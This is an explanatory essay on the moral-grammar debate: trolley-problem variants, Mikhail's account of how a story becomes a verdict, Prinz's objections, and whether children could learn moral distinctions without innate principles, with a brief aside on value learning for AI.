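# Is there an innate moral faculty? What moral judgments reveal about the mind and about human values

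## What a moral faculty would be, and what the alternatives are

Moral psychologists have long disputed where people's judgments of right and wrong come from. One view is that humans have an innate moral faculty, a part of the mind used only for making these judgments. The rival view is that no such part exists, and that people judge acts using their emotions, their grasp of cause and effect and of other people's intentions, and what they have learned from those around them, all of which they also use for other purposes. The idea of a moral faculty was popular in the eighteenth century and returned in the late twentieth, this time modelled on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with unconscious knowledge of the principles of grammar.

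A moral judgment is a verdict that an act is permissible, forbidden or obligatory, or that it is more or less wrong. Much of the modern dispute starts from a puzzle about such verdicts. Most people think it permissible to turn a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Most think it wrong to push a man into the trolley's path, though that too would kill one person and save five. A rule against killing would forbid both acts, and a rule to save as many people as possible would allow both. People seem to follow some other principle, and many cannot say what it is.

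### Four trolley cases

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, and other philosophers soon added variants. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman describe four variants they presented to visitors to a website, who were asked whether the act in each was morally permissible.

In the switch case, Denise is riding a trolley when the driver shouts that the brakes have failed, then faints. Five people are on the track ahead, and the banks are too steep for them to climb in time. Denise can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, or do nothing and let the five die. In the footbridge case, Frank is standing on a bridge over the track and sees an out-of-control trolley heading toward five people. Only a very heavy weight will stop it, and the only one available is a large man with a backpack who is also on the bridge.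 Frank can shove him onto the track or let the five die.

Denise and Frank differ in at least three ways. Frank needs the man's body to stop the trolley, while Denise's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. Denise redirects a danger that already exists, and Frank exposes the man to a new one. Frank also has to touch the man. The two cases show that people care about something besides the number of deaths, but they don't show what it is.

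The other two cases are more closely matched. In the loop-means case, Ned is walking near the tracks, beside a switch that will send the trolley onto a side track, which rejoins the main line before reaching the five. A heavy man is standing on the side track with his back turned, and hitting him will slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. In the loop-weight case, Oscar has the same switch and loop, but a heavy object on the side track will slow the trolley, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. If the man were absent, Oscar would still throw the switch, but Ned would have no reason to, because the trolley would come round and kill the five. Both men throw a switch to redirect an existing danger, killing one person to save five. Ned uses the harm to reach his goal, while Oscar foresees it but does not use it, a difference known as the means/side-effect distinction.

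Frank and Ned both use a man as a means, so a difference in how people judge them mostly reflects the shove and the new danger. Denise and Oscar both kill as a side effect and differ mainly in the loop.

People are more willing to accept Oscar's act than Ned's, but the difference is much smaller than the one between Denise's and Frank's. One principle that would distinguish Oscar's act from Ned's is the principle of double effect, under which a harmful act may be permissible if the harm is a side effect, not a means, and the good outweighs it. But the loop pair does not quite isolate an abstract principle. The philosopher Jesse Prinz points out in a commentary on the chapter that Ned's case also creates a more violent image, because a man's body stops the trolley.

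### Six claims in one phrase

If people do draw the means/side-effect distinction, we still need to know what would make a moral faculty responsible for it. The philosopher Ron Mallon, in a second commentary, pointed out that judging an act involves two steps. Somebody watching Frank first has to work out what he is doing, what he intends and what will follow. Then they have to use that description to judge whether the act is forbidden. The first step is not special to morality, since people also do it when they watch tennis. So a moral faculty, if there is one, must be a mental system specialised for the second step, turning descriptions of acts into moral judgments. Hauser and colleagues replied that this had been their view all along.

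Mallon also divided the proposal into separate claims: that the system is specialised, that it is innate, that all humans have it, that it operates before moral judgment and, in a stronger version, that it produces the judgment independently of emotion and reasoning. The claim that it is specialised covers three more: that the system's proper work is morality, that it draws on limited information and hides its workings from conscious thought, and that it has its own place in the brain. Bundling such claims goes back to 1983, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine features he thought typical of mental "modules". Psychologists have since treated the list as a diagnostic checklist, although Fodor regarded none of the nine as strictly necessary. It is better to assess the claims separately, because one can be true when another is false.

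A system is specialised, or domain-specific, if it serves only one subject matter, here morality. A general-purpose, or domain-general, system serves many, both moral and nonmoral. A system can be innate and necessary for a task without being specialised for it. Hauser and colleagues give the example of vocal imitation, which children need to learn spoken words and which is innate but not specific to language. Moral judgment likewise requires memory, since nobody could weigh an act they immediately forgot, but people also use memory to find their way home.

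An encapsulated system uses only a restricted set of information, whatever else the person knows or believes. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, cite an experiment in which people were reluctant to eat fudge moulded to look like feces, because knowing it was fudge did not stop their disgust. But a specialised system need not be encapsulated. An internet search engine does one kind of job and can draw on the whole internet. Hauser and colleagues themselves doubt that morality is encapsulated as grammar is. Linguists who discover a rule of grammar go on talking as before, but people who learn that they have been relying on the principle of double effect may well start judging moral cases differently.

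"Innate", the most contested of these terms, describes an ability that develops reliably without being learned from experience of its subject matter. A specialised ability need not be innate. Reading is an example, because writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism for it. Barrett and Kurzban still think it plausible that heavy practice gives readers a mechanism for recognising text that is separate from the one they use for other objects. If so, a person could lose one and keep the other.

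A norm can also be universal without being innate. Prinz argues that societies that let their members kill one another do not last, and that an attempted killing provokes anger and reprisal anywhere, so nearly every society would arrive at a norm against killing without an inborn rule. In *Is morality a gadget?*, Heyes (2019) makes the related point that what one generation learns from another can be the same everywhere, even though people often use the word "culture" for whatever differs between groups.

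Greene and Young (2020) conclude that many neural systems shape moral thinking and that none so far appears to be specifically moral. In their account, the central systems represent the value of actions and outcomes, and other systems, for representing mental states and for following rules and goals, inform and adjust them. This is strong evidence against a moral organ in its own part of the brain, but weaker evidence against specialisation itself. Barrett and Kurzban observe that each wire in a stereo has its function, but the wires cross and overlap, so cutting out a three-inch square would not neatly remove one function and spare the rest. A specialised system spread out like that might never show up as a selective deficit, an impairment of one capacity that leaves others intact.

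The last claim is about causal order. Its weak form is that some analysis of the act comes before the judgment. Almost everyone accepts this, including Prinz, but it does not favour a moral faculty, because the analysis can be general-purpose. Prinz notes that psychopaths, for instance, have no trouble recognising that one person is hurting another on purpose. The strong form is that the analysis produces the verdict by itself, and that emotion and deliberate reasoning come afterwards, if at all. If the strong form is right, switching off a person's emotions should damage only their conduct and leave their moral judgments normal.

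### The main positions

The main positions differ on whether the machinery of moral judgment is innate or learned, specialised or general, and one system or several. Almost all of them are qualified answers to these questions.

| Position | Innate or learned | Specialised or general | One system or several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal moral grammar | Innate principles, adjusted by culture | Specialised principles, applied to general-purpose analysis of acts | One faculty, perhaps with parts |
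| Innate foundations | Innate readiness, with learned virtues on top | Specialised, each for its own kind of problem | Several |
| Learned sentiments | Learned | General | Several |
| Culturally built specialisation | Part innate, part learned from other people | The innate part general, the learned part specialised | Several, of two kinds |
| Scattered mechanisms | Possibly innate | Probably general | Several, perhaps very many |

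The universal moral grammar hypothesis, proposed by Hauser and colleagues and by the legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail, holds that all humans share innate, unconscious moral principles, with limited room for cultural variation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* treats it as a hybrid view because it combines innate and cultural factors. The hypothesis is based on the linguistic analogy, the proposal that moral knowledge resembles knowledge of grammar. The strong version of the analogy says that the two work alike, with dedicated machinery, innate principles and characteristic breakdowns after brain damage. The weak version only applies linguists' questions to morality: what does a competent adult know, how did they come to know it, and is any of that knowledge specific to morality? The weak version could be useful even if there were no moral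 faculty, as Mallon grants.

Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, also think that evolution prepared the mind for morality, but they propose several modules where the grammarians propose a single faculty. They surveyed five works, two on moral universals, two on cultural variation and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates, and found reactions to suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy in all five. They added purity to the list. They suggest that a small module handles each of these four concerns by producing flashes of approval or disapproval, and that cultures build very different sets of virtues on top. These modules may not be specialised for morality. By their account, the purity module evolved to deal with microbes and parasites. Its output becomes a moral intuition when another person's conduct triggers it.

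Prinz's theory does not require anything specifically moral to be innate. He holds that judging stealing wrong means having a sentiment about it, a standing disposition to feel anger at thieves and guilt when one steals. Children could acquire such sentiments by being punished and by copying the anger of adults. They would need only the ability to classify acts, to feel sad when punished and to imitate.

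Cecilia Heyes argues that mental processes can be specialised without being innate, though the two are usually paired. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) covers social norms in general, from eye contact to killing, and distinguishes two sets of processes. Fast, automatic processes, such as learning from reward, are genetically inherited and shared with many other animals. Slow, explicit processes, which let people think and argue about what their group allows or forbids, are specialised for norms, and each child builds them up through dealings with other people, much as it learns to read. How far this account applies to morality in particular is less certain. In the 2019 paper, Heyes had allowed that morality might involve no dedicated mechanisms, and admitted having so far failed to find out whether it was a culturally built "gadget" of this kind.

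Mallon himself suggests that the mechanisms behind moral judgment may be innate, and may even produce judgments that fit universal principles, yet still be a "messy mishmash" with no unity. His suggestion relies on the difference between an external account, which gives principles that fit people's judgments, and an internal account, which describes the mechanisms that produce them. Joshua Greene reaches a similar conclusion in *The rise of moral cognition*, where he compares morality with the concept of a vehicle. A bicycle and a sailing boat do the same job but share hardly any parts, so nobody would expect to find a common vehicle mechanism in them.

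### Competence, performance, and principles people cannot state

Linguistics also distinguishes competence from performance. Competence is a person's underlying knowledge, while performance is what they say or do once memory, mood, attention and other factors intervene. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the language. Similarly, someone who judges a stranger harshly after a bad day may not hold the principle that the judgment suggests.

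Operative principles produce a judgment, and expressed principles are those a person cites to explain it. Hauser and colleagues illustrate the gap with baseball. A fielder runs to where the ball will land, so the brain must be computing something about its path. But few fielders could state the computation, and knowing the equation for a parabola would hardly help them catch the ball. In the trolley cases, a person who condemns Frank "because killing is wrong" but excuses Denise, who also kills someone, must be relying on more than the principle they express.

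Competence and performance can be very hard to tell apart, even though both are easy to define. Lewis Petrinovich and colleagues reported in 1993 that people facing trolley dilemmas prefer to save relatives and friends over strangers. Mallon asks what to make of this preference if evolution built it into the mechanism that produces moral judgments. The philosopher John Rawls, who first drew the comparison with grammar at length, set aside judgments in which a person stands to gain, so he would probably have called the preference a distortion. But a psychologist describing the mechanism would have to include it. In their reply, Hauser and colleagues declined to say whether such biases belong to competence or to performance.

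Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, judgments or statements, usually so that an AI system can act on it. Mallon's question arises whenever this is done with recorded moral judgments. If one faculty with its own principles produced the judgments, those principles would be a natural first guess at the values behind them. But judgments produced by a mixture of mechanisms may reflect favouritism, disgust or habit as well as what the person would stand by on reflection.

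## The analogy with grammar and how a moral grammar would work

Adam Smith compared the rules of justice with the rules of grammar in the eighteenth century, but the modern comparison comes from section 9 of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Native speakers can tell that a sentence is well formed, though few can say what makes it so. Rawls wrote that the linguist's task is to find principles that "make the same discriminations as the native speaker", and he warned that such principles go far beyond the rules people can recite. He thought moral philosophers faced the same task. Everyday precepts such as "keep your promises" would not be enough to reproduce people's judgments about what is just, and a full account might even need fairly sophisticated mathematics.

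Rawls took a method from Chomsky, in which the theorist treats people's judgments as data and looks for principles from which those judgments follow. He did not claim in that passage that children are born with principles of justice, and Mallon reads him as leaving open what goes on in people's heads. He later dropped the analogy, and Hauser and colleagues remark with some surprise that it is absent from *Justice as Fairness*, one of his last books.

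### What the grammarians borrowed

Later writers made stronger claims for the analogy. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who had defended it since the 1970s, suggested in 1999 that the principle of double effect might be "built into" people. This goes further than Rawls, because it places a particular principle in the mind. Another philosopher, Susan Dwyer, took Chomsky's argument that children end up knowing more than their experience could have taught them and applied it to morality. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke named the larger idea in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998). Mikhail then developed it in a doctoral thesis on Rawls and, in 2011, a book. Hauser brought it to a wider public in *Moral Minds* (2006) and, with Young and Cushman, tested it on visitors to their website.

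The moral grammarians all wanted rules that work unconsciously. Hauser and colleagues illustrate this with the English contraction of "is". A speaker can shorten "Ann is tall" to "Ann's tall", but cannot shorten "Joe is taller than Ann is" to "Joe is taller than Ann's". Young children do not make this mistake, though nobody teaches them the rule. The Chomskyan explanation is that children start out with a principle that the shortened form is too weak to stand without another word after it. The moral grammarians suspect that equally unconscious rules lead people to excuse Denise and condemn Frank.

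Hauser and colleagues also wanted to explain how people can judge acts they have never come across. A speaker who knows a limited number of words can produce and understand any number of sentences, because grammar has rules for combining them. Nobody could store a separate verdict for every possible act either. They propose that people store principles with empty slots for an agent, an intention, an action, a recipient and a consequence, and fill in the slots from each case. The order matters, as it does in a sentence. "Mother gratuitously hits three-year-old son" and "three-year-old son gratuitously hits mother" have the same parts, but most people would judge the first much more harshly.

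The third idea borrowed from linguistics explains why moral systems vary. In the version of Chomsky's theory that Hauser and colleagues use, all languages share certain principles, and each language also sets a limited number of switches, or parameters, such as whether a verb comes before or after its object. A child can set a switch after hearing a few sentences, without learning the pattern case by case. In the moral version, everyone would share certain principles, and each culture would set the exceptions. Hauser and colleagues give the example of killing, which every culture generally forbids, though cultures differ over when it is allowed and who may do it. In several Arabic countries, they write, a wife's relatives are expected to kill her if her husband catches her in adultery, while in the American South of the past it was up to the husband.

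Parameters make a language easier to learn by narrowing the options, so there must be some conceivable languages that no child could acquire in the normal way. A moral grammar with parameters would likewise make some moral codes unlearnable. This is one of the riskier predictions of the strong version of the analogy. The weak version, which only takes its questions from linguistics, does not predict this.

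### Four models of moral judgment

If people have a moral grammar, it must operate at some point between seeing an act and condemning it. Hauser and colleagues compare four simple models of what happens in between.

In the first model, a person sees an event, reasons from principles to a judgment, and only then feels any emotion. Hauser and colleagues call this the Kantian model and associate it with the developmental psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied moral growth mainly through the reasons children gave. If the model is right, people should usually be able to justify their judgments.

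In the second model, named after David Hume, the event triggers a feeling, the feeling produces the judgment, and reasoning supplies a justification later. Jonathan Haidt defends a view of this type. The third model combines emotion and reasoning. The neurologist Antonio Damasio holds that both go into every moral judgment, while Joshua Greene holds that emotion dominates in "personal" cases like Frank's shove and reasoning in "impersonal" ones like Denise's switch. A mixed model also needs a way to reach a judgment when emotion and reasoning conflict.

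Hauser and colleagues favour the fourth model, which they call Rawlsian. In this model, the mind first unconsciously breaks the act down into its causes, intentions and consequences. This analysis produces the judgment, and emotion and reasoning come afterwards.

Champions of moral grammar object mainly that the other three models leave out a step. If people recoil from what Frank does but not from what Denise does, their feelings must be responding to some difference between the two acts that they have already registered. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) describe this as the reason these champions doubt whether judgment depends on emotion at all. But the argument establishes only the weak form of the fourth model, which Prinz also accepts.

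The strong form implies that a loss of emotion would damage only conduct, whereas the second and third models imply that it would damage moral judgment as well. Hauser and colleagues also use the cases of Ned and Oscar to argue against Greene. Both men throw a switch, so both acts are impersonal, and Greene's distinction doesn't explain why people judge them differently.

That is a fair objection to Greene's personal and impersonal categories, but not to every account based on emotion. In a note to their chapter, Hauser and colleagues mention an alternative from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Someone picturing Ned's case may imagine the man jumping clear, which would ruin the rescue. In Oscar's case, the same jump would be welcome. The two scenes could therefore feel different even though neither involves a shove.

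Proponents of the strong form soon moved away from it. By the time Hauser and colleagues answered their critics, data from patients with brain damage had led them to allow that emotion may shape the moral faculty's inputs in some difficult dilemmas. Young and Cushman later joined Greene in arguing that several systems produce moral judgments.

### From a story to a verdict

Mikhail gives the most detailed account available of what the analysis consists of, which the four models leave unspecified. In *Elements of Moral Cognition*, he defines a moral grammar as "a complex and largely unconscious system of moral rules, concepts, and principles" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). To find out what the system contains, he proposes in *Universal moral grammar* (2007) asking people to judge carefully chosen cases, most of them drawn from branches of law such as crime and torts, and then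 looking for rules that yield the same judgments. He follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can study any information-processing system by asking what problem it solves, what procedure it uses and what hardware it runs on. Mikhail concentrates on the first question.

In his model, the mind judges a story in two stages. "Conversion rules" turn the story into a structured description of the acts in it. "Deontic rules", which cover what is forbidden, permissible or obligatory, then turn the description into a verdict.

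The first stage involves a lot of work because a trolley story leaves so much out. Readers of Denise's story have to supply what she is trying to achieve, whether the man on the side track would agree to be hit, and that it is bad to die. Mikhail breaks this work into five steps.

A reader first picks out the acts and events and puts them in chronological order. The reader then works out what causes what. "Killing" someone becomes doing something that causes a death, and "letting someone die" becomes failing to prevent one. Next, the reader judges the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing something bad is good. Fourth, the reader infers the agent's intentions. Mikhail suggests that people apply something like a presumption of innocence, and assume that an agent is aiming at the good effect unless the story gives them reason to think otherwise. (If Denise had a grudge against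 the man on the side track, the rest of the analysis would change.) Last, the reader checks whether the agent does anything prohibited and, if so, where it occurs in the agent's plan.

Mikhail draws the result as a tree. The trunk runs from the agent's act, through each step that helps bring about the goal, up to the goal. Everything on the trunk below the goal is a means. Side effects are on the branches, because the agent's act causes them but the plan does not depend on them. One can usually tell whether an event is a means or a side effect by asking whether the plan would still work without it.

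The second stage applies rules that Mikhail takes from law and common morality:

- The rule against battery forbids purposely or knowingly causing harmful or offensive contact with a person who has not consented to it.
- The rule against homicide does the same for causing a person's death.
- The rescue rule forbids failing to prevent a death or serious injury that one could easily prevent, as long as this would not mean risking one's own life or breaking a more fundamental rule.

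An act that breaks one of these rules is wrong unless something justifies it. In trolley cases, the justification is the principle of double effect, which in Mikhail's version has four conditions. The agent must not intend the prohibited act itself, as a means or a goal. The agent must intend the good effects and not the bad ones. The good effects must outweigh the bad, and there must be no morally better option.

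Denise's tree has a short trunk. She turns the trolley, it leaves the main track, and the five people live. The trolley also hits the man on the side track, but hitting him does nothing to save the five, so the collision and the resulting death belong on a branch. The collision is battery, because the man has not consented and Denise knows it will happen, and the death is homicide. On the face of it, then, turning the trolley is forbidden. But she intends to save the five, and she intends neither the battery nor the death. Five lives outweigh one, and her only other option is to do nothing, which would leave five people dead instead of one. She meets all four conditions, so turning the trolley is permissible. It is not obligatory, because the rescue rule does not require anyone to break a more fundamental rule to save people, and this rescue would kill a man.

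Frank's trunk is longer. He shoves the man, the man lands on the track, the trolley hits him and stops, and the five people live. Two of these steps, the shove and the collision, are batteries, and both are on the trunk because the plan fails without them. The numbers are the same as in Denise's case, but Frank fails the first condition because he intends the batteries as means, so double effect cannot justify the shove. The rescue rule cannot justify it either, because that rule does not extend to rescues that break a more fundamental rule, so the shove is forbidden.

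Even in Frank's case, the man's death is on a branch, because if the man somehow survived the collision, the trolley would still stop and Frank would have everything he wanted. This is a well-known loophole in the principle of double effect, since Frank could say that he wanted only the man's weight, not his death. Mikhail closes it by looking at the battery, since Frank cannot deny that he intended the trolley to hit the man.

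The same procedure gives verdicts for the two loop cases.

| Case | How the act saves the five | The battery is a | The death is a | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise (switch) | The trolley leaves the main track | Side effect | Side effect | Permissible |
| Frank (footbridge) | The trolley hits the man and stops | Means | Side effect | Forbidden |
| Ned (loop-means) | The trolley hits the man and slows | Means | Side effect | Forbidden |
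| Oscar (loop-weight) | The trolley hits the heavy object and slows | Side effect | Side effect | Permissible |

### How good is the derivation?

Unlike most theories of moral judgment, Mikhail's account is explicit enough that it could be shown false. Martin (2012) rejects the theory in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* but counts this explicitness as a virtue.

People's answers don't fully match the verdicts in the table. The rules forbid what Ned does, but slightly more than half of the respondents to the web survey accepted it. The rules also treat Denise and Oscar alike, but fewer people accepted Oscar's act than Denise's. So double effect cannot be the only influence on their answers. In a further study with about 300 people, Hauser and colleagues tested whether judgments depend on whether the agent acts or merely fails to act, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether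 the agent touches the victim. They found the expected difference in 17 of 18 pairs of cases. Double effect concerns only the second of these influences, so a moral grammar would have to accommodate the other two or explain them as something outside the grammar.

Men and women judge some moral cases differently, and people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. Martin argues that Mikhail's grammar cannot explain these patterns, so either it contains the wrong rules or a grammar is the wrong kind of model. Wrong rules would be a much less serious problem, because linguists often revise a rule without giving up on grammar. Hauser and colleagues already suspect that double effect may not be stated at the right level of abstraction. But a theory that gained a new rule for every new bias would soon be no more than a list of the judgments it was meant to explain.

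Mikhail writes that the evidence from psychology, linguistics, anthropology and neuroscience gives "at least modest support" to the hypothesis of an innate moral faculty, but that none of it is conclusive.

It is also unclear how much of the derivation is specifically moral. In Hauser and colleagues' account, general-purpose systems describe the act, and only the principles applied to that description belong to the moral faculty. They compare this with hearing speech. In one experiment, babies less than two days old showed no preference for human speech over the calls of rhesus monkeys. In another, cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, could divide up a continuous stream of speech using the same statistical cues as human infants. People may therefore use general-purpose systems to hear speech even if their grammar is specialised.

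Under this division, much of the analysis in Mikhail's account falls outside the moral faculty. General-purpose abilities order events, trace causes and work out intentions, and they also determine whether a harm is a means or a side effect. The moral faculty supplies only the prohibitions, the justification and perhaps the judgment that an effect is good or bad.

Even that claim may be too strong, because Hauser and colleagues concede that the three influences they found might enter earlier, while the mind is still forming its description of the act. The means/side-effect distinction would then be part of how people understand actions in general. They suggest testing whether it also affects nonmoral judgments. If it does, the best-known principle of the supposed moral grammar might not be a moral principle.

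### Prinz's disanalogies

Prinz's objections to the analogy do not depend on the details of Mikhail's proposal. He lists five ways morality seems to differ from language, and Hauser and colleagues answer only one of them directly.

Children learn a first language easily, but a person who misses the early years may never fully master one. Prinz doubts that morality has such a critical period. Reports on children who grew up in isolation, such as Genie in California and the wild boy of Aveyron in France, do not mention profound moral deficits. Adults also take on new values through religious conversion or feminism, apparently in much the same way as they acquired their old ones. Hauser and colleagues reply that it is too early to tell. Linguists could identify a critical period only because they already had a good description of what a mature speaker knows, and nobody has systematically compared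 learning a first moral system with learning a second. This is a reasonable answer to what Prinz himself calls anecdotal evidence, but they offer no evidence of their own that morality has a critical period. They had asked in the original chapter whether newcomers to a culture must memorise its moral rules as laboriously as a foreign vocabulary, but their reply makes clear that they were not claiming this.

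Prinz's second point is that children usually learn grammar without anyone correcting their mistakes, whereas adults scold and punish them for moral mistakes and openly show anger at other people's wrongdoing. Hauser and colleagues do not reply to this. Prinz admits that no parent teaches a child to distinguish pushing a man off a footbridge from diverting a trolley, but he thinks children could extend what they learn from simpler cases. Whether they could is part of the debate over whether morality is learnable.

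The third disanalogy concerns parameters, because Prinz cannot see what the switches in a moral grammar would be. People who disagree about welfare, for instance, are weighing equality against the idea that people should keep what they earn, and these look like two principles rather than two settings of one. Rules about harm hardly fit better. Cultures variously permit harm to animals, criminals, women, children, outsiders or teenagers undergoing an initiation, and they differ just as widely in how much harm they allow. One could posit a parameter for every disputed question, but then the concept would explain nothing.

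Hauser and colleagues do not take this up in their reply, but their chapter partly answers it. They say there that the analogy doesn't depend on parameters and that other Chomskyan theories would serve equally well. But they expect any such theory to limit how much cultures can vary, and Prinz's complaint is that he sees no limit. They come closest to describing an actual setting when they discuss incest in their answer to Mallon. They suggest that evolution has given people a default rule against sex with close relatives, from parents and siblings out to roughly first cousins, which a culture can modify to some extent. The proposal is definite, but the rule looks more like an adjustable bias than a switch.

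The fourth difference is that speakers of one language do not think that speakers of another are in error, while people in a moral conflict usually assume that their own values are the only acceptable ones. Hauser and colleagues do not reply to this point. A defender could say that a system for judging acts will naturally judge foreigners' acts too, whereas a grammar of English does not apply to Chinese sentences. The difference is real, but it is weak evidence about whether the machinery behind moral judgment is specialised.

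Finally, language has several levels of representation, including sound, sentence structure and meaning, and Prinz finds no such range in morality. The reply does not address this as an objection, though it says that the moral faculty may turn out to have separate parts, as the language faculty does. The chapter had compared bodily movements with the sounds of speech. Raising an elbow means little by itself, but it can be part of swinging the elbow into someone's face, which can be part of a larger event. But these are levels in the description of actions, and people describe actions for many reasons besides judging them morally. Prinz makes the same objection to the claim that moral principles combine elements as sentences do. On his view, the combining happens in the description, and morality adds the attitude that the act is wrong. Some of Mikhail's steps are distinctively moral, such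 as finding the batteries in a plan, so they may be a better place to look for moral levels.

Prinz has a more general objection, which also received no direct reply. Hauser and colleagues say that language and morality both have an innate and universal basis, unconscious rules, and elements that combine, and that both can break down separately from other abilities. Prinz points out that vision and the control of movement have all four features too, so one could just as well speak of a "vision analogy" or a "motor analogy". The chapter gives him some support, because its main example of unconscious knowledge is a fielder running to catch a baseball.

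This is a more serious problem for the strong version of the analogy than most of the five disanalogies, because it suggests that the features morality shares with language are common to much of the mind. It is much less of a problem for the weak version, since questions from linguistics can be useful even if questions from vision science would be too. It also doesn't refute the claim that a moral faculty exists. In his 2023 *mentalist theory of ethics and law*, the legal scholar Matthias Mahlmann still looks for universal principles specific to moral thinking, but he calls "universal moral grammar" a metaphor for the idea.

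### When people learn the rule

Hauser and colleagues point out that learning a moral principle can change how people judge, which may be the most significant difference between morality and grammar. Their discussion of euthanasia suggests how this might happen. When they wrote, the American Medical Association allowed doctors to let a terminally ill patient die by withdrawing life support, but not to give the patient a fatal overdose. This fits a widespread tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions. Yet many people in medicine find the distinction meaningless when they look at it directly. The philosopher James Rachels made the distinction look worse with a story about a greedy uncle who wants his nephew's inheritance. In one version the uncle drowns the boy in the bath, and in the other he watches him drown and does nothing. Few people judge the uncle less harshly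 in the second version.

People who read Rachels may still feel that an overdose is worse than withdrawing treatment, but they now have a reason to distrust the feeling, and some will revise their judgment. Nobody who learns the rule about contracting "is" feels any pressure to give it up. Hauser and colleagues allowed for such revision in their web survey by using only each visitor's answer to the first dilemma, because people who had already thought about one case might change their answers to the next to be consistent.

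## Whether children could learn moral distinctions without innate moral principles

Few parents explain to a child that using someone to stop a trolley is worse than hitting them as a side effect, yet many adults' judgments follow this distinction. Chomsky based his case for innate grammar on similar gaps between what children hear and what they end up knowing, and the moral grammarians base much of their case on them too. Philosophers call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, because the evidence a child gets (the "stimulus") seems too thin to account for what the child learns.

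### The argument and its premises

The linguistic version, as Prinz lays it out in *Is Morality Innate?*, carries over to morality in four steps:

1. By a certain age, children follow a particular rule or draw a particular distinction.
2. The evidence they have met by then fits that rule, but it fits many other rules too.
3. General-purpose learning would not lead them to this rule in preference to the others.
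4. So something innate, and specific to the subject, must narrow the choice.

In 1999, Susan Dwyer applied the argument to the difference between moral rules, such as not kicking strangers, and conventional ones, such as not wearing pajamas to the office. Psychologists in the tradition of Elliot Turiel say that people consider moral breaches more serious, wrong because they hurt someone, and wrong even if the authorities allowed them. Children begin to treat the two kinds of breach differently between the ages of two and three. Dwyer points out that parents punish both kinds and do not explain the difference. Parenting also varies widely, yet children all over the world seem to draw the same distinction.

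Mikhail's version of the argument concerns the principle of double effect. To judge Denise's and Frank's actions according to his rules, a child would have to keep track of goals, means, side effects and acts of battery, and it is hard to imagine how anyone would have taught the child to do this.

### What young children know

Prinz, drawing on work by Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich, doubts that Turiel's three tests identify moral rules. Eating the last cookie without offering to share it is morally wrong but not very serious. Going to work naked is very serious, but it is wrong only because of a convention. Some people think it immoral to clean a toilet with the national flag, though this hurts nobody, and some Jews hold that their dietary laws bind them only because God commanded them. Children who pass the tests may therefore know that some breaches are serious, hurt people and cannot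 be waived, without having a concept of morality as such. They would then know less than Dwyer supposed, but we would still need to explain how they know it.

There is less evidence about double effect in young children. *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children* (Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian, 2010) reports three experiments with 207 preschoolers and 28 adults. The large majority of the children, aged three to five, thought it right to hurt one person to save five, but not to hurt five to save one. Most of them rejected hurting one to save five if the agent had to touch the victim. Adults show roughly this pattern with Denise and Frank, but a rule against harmful physical contact could produce it without double effect. Sydney Levine and Alan Leslie have since argued, in *Preschoolers Use the Means Principle in Their Moral Judgments* (2022), that children of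 this age do respond to whether a harm is a means. But by the age of four, children have been praised, scolded and talked to for years, so these studies cannot show whether the knowledge is innate.

Children everywhere learn to talk in much the same stages, and nativists might hope to find a similar sequence in moral development. The best-known proposal is Kohlberg's six stages, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Prinz reports that people skip stages and slip back, that more educated people tend to reach higher stages, and that people in small village societies reason only at the third. A biologically timed change such as puberty does not depend on education in this way. But Kohlberg studied how people justify their judgments, and a nativist could reply that the judgments themselves develop on a more regular schedule.

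### What adults show them

Parents' behavior seems to weaken the claim that children have little evidence for distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones. Prinz cites research showing that parents respond to moral breaches by asserting their power and talking about other people's rights, and to conventional breaches by reasoning and appealing to social order. Researchers have observed this difference with three-year-olds, and also in Japan and India. At a party with four children aged about eighteen months, Prinz noticed that parents reacted angrily when one child hurt another and made the offender sit in the corner or say sorry, but never got angry about etiquette. Other children also react differently to the two kinds of breach, teasing a child who comes to school in pajamas but getting angry at one who starts fights.

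Dwyer could answer that this covers only the things children actually do. No child learns from experience that it is wrong to be an axe murderer or an embezzler. Prinz replies that adults tell children not to harm others, and that children can apply this formula to new cases. Where there is no such formula, as with rules about sex or rank, he expects children to be bad at guessing what adults think. He challenges nativists to find a case where children guess correctly without enough instruction.

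Double effect looks like a better candidate than embezzlement for a distinction that children need innate moral principles to learn. Under the rule "Do not harm others", Denise's act is wrong as well as Frank's, so a child who simply extended that rule would disagree with most adults about Denise. Prinz, however, explains the trolley judgments by how typical and how vivid each killing is.

A child raised with no moral training would provide a more direct test. The closest case is Victor, the wild boy of Aveyron, who came out of a French forest in 1799 aged about twelve. His teacher, the physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, wanted to know whether he had a sense of justice. After Victor had worked well for two hours and expected praise, Itard threw the boy's books around the room and dragged him toward a dark closet where he had been locked up before. Victor had always submitted to punishments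 he deserved, but this time he braced himself against the doorposts, fought, and finally bit Itard's hand. Itard took this as "incontestable proof" that Victor could recognize injustice.

Prinz is not convinced. By then Itard had long been punishing Victor for stealing, so the boy had already been trained. Even rats can react violently when punishment suddenly replaces a reward they expected. The anecdote is too ambiguous to support either side.

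### How punishment could produce a conscience

Prinz gives his own account of moral learning partly in that paper and partly in the commentary on Hauser and colleagues. It starts with a child who has no moral attitudes. The child does something her caregivers dislike, and they scold her or withdraw their affection. Because she depends on them, the threat to the relationship makes her sad. After this has happened a few times, she connects the sadness with the act and begins to feel sad when she merely thinks of doing it again. Prinz considers this sadness already a kind of guilt, because he thinks guilt is sadness about one's own conduct. Guilty people also try to make amends, but a child could discover for herself that making amends appeases angry parents.

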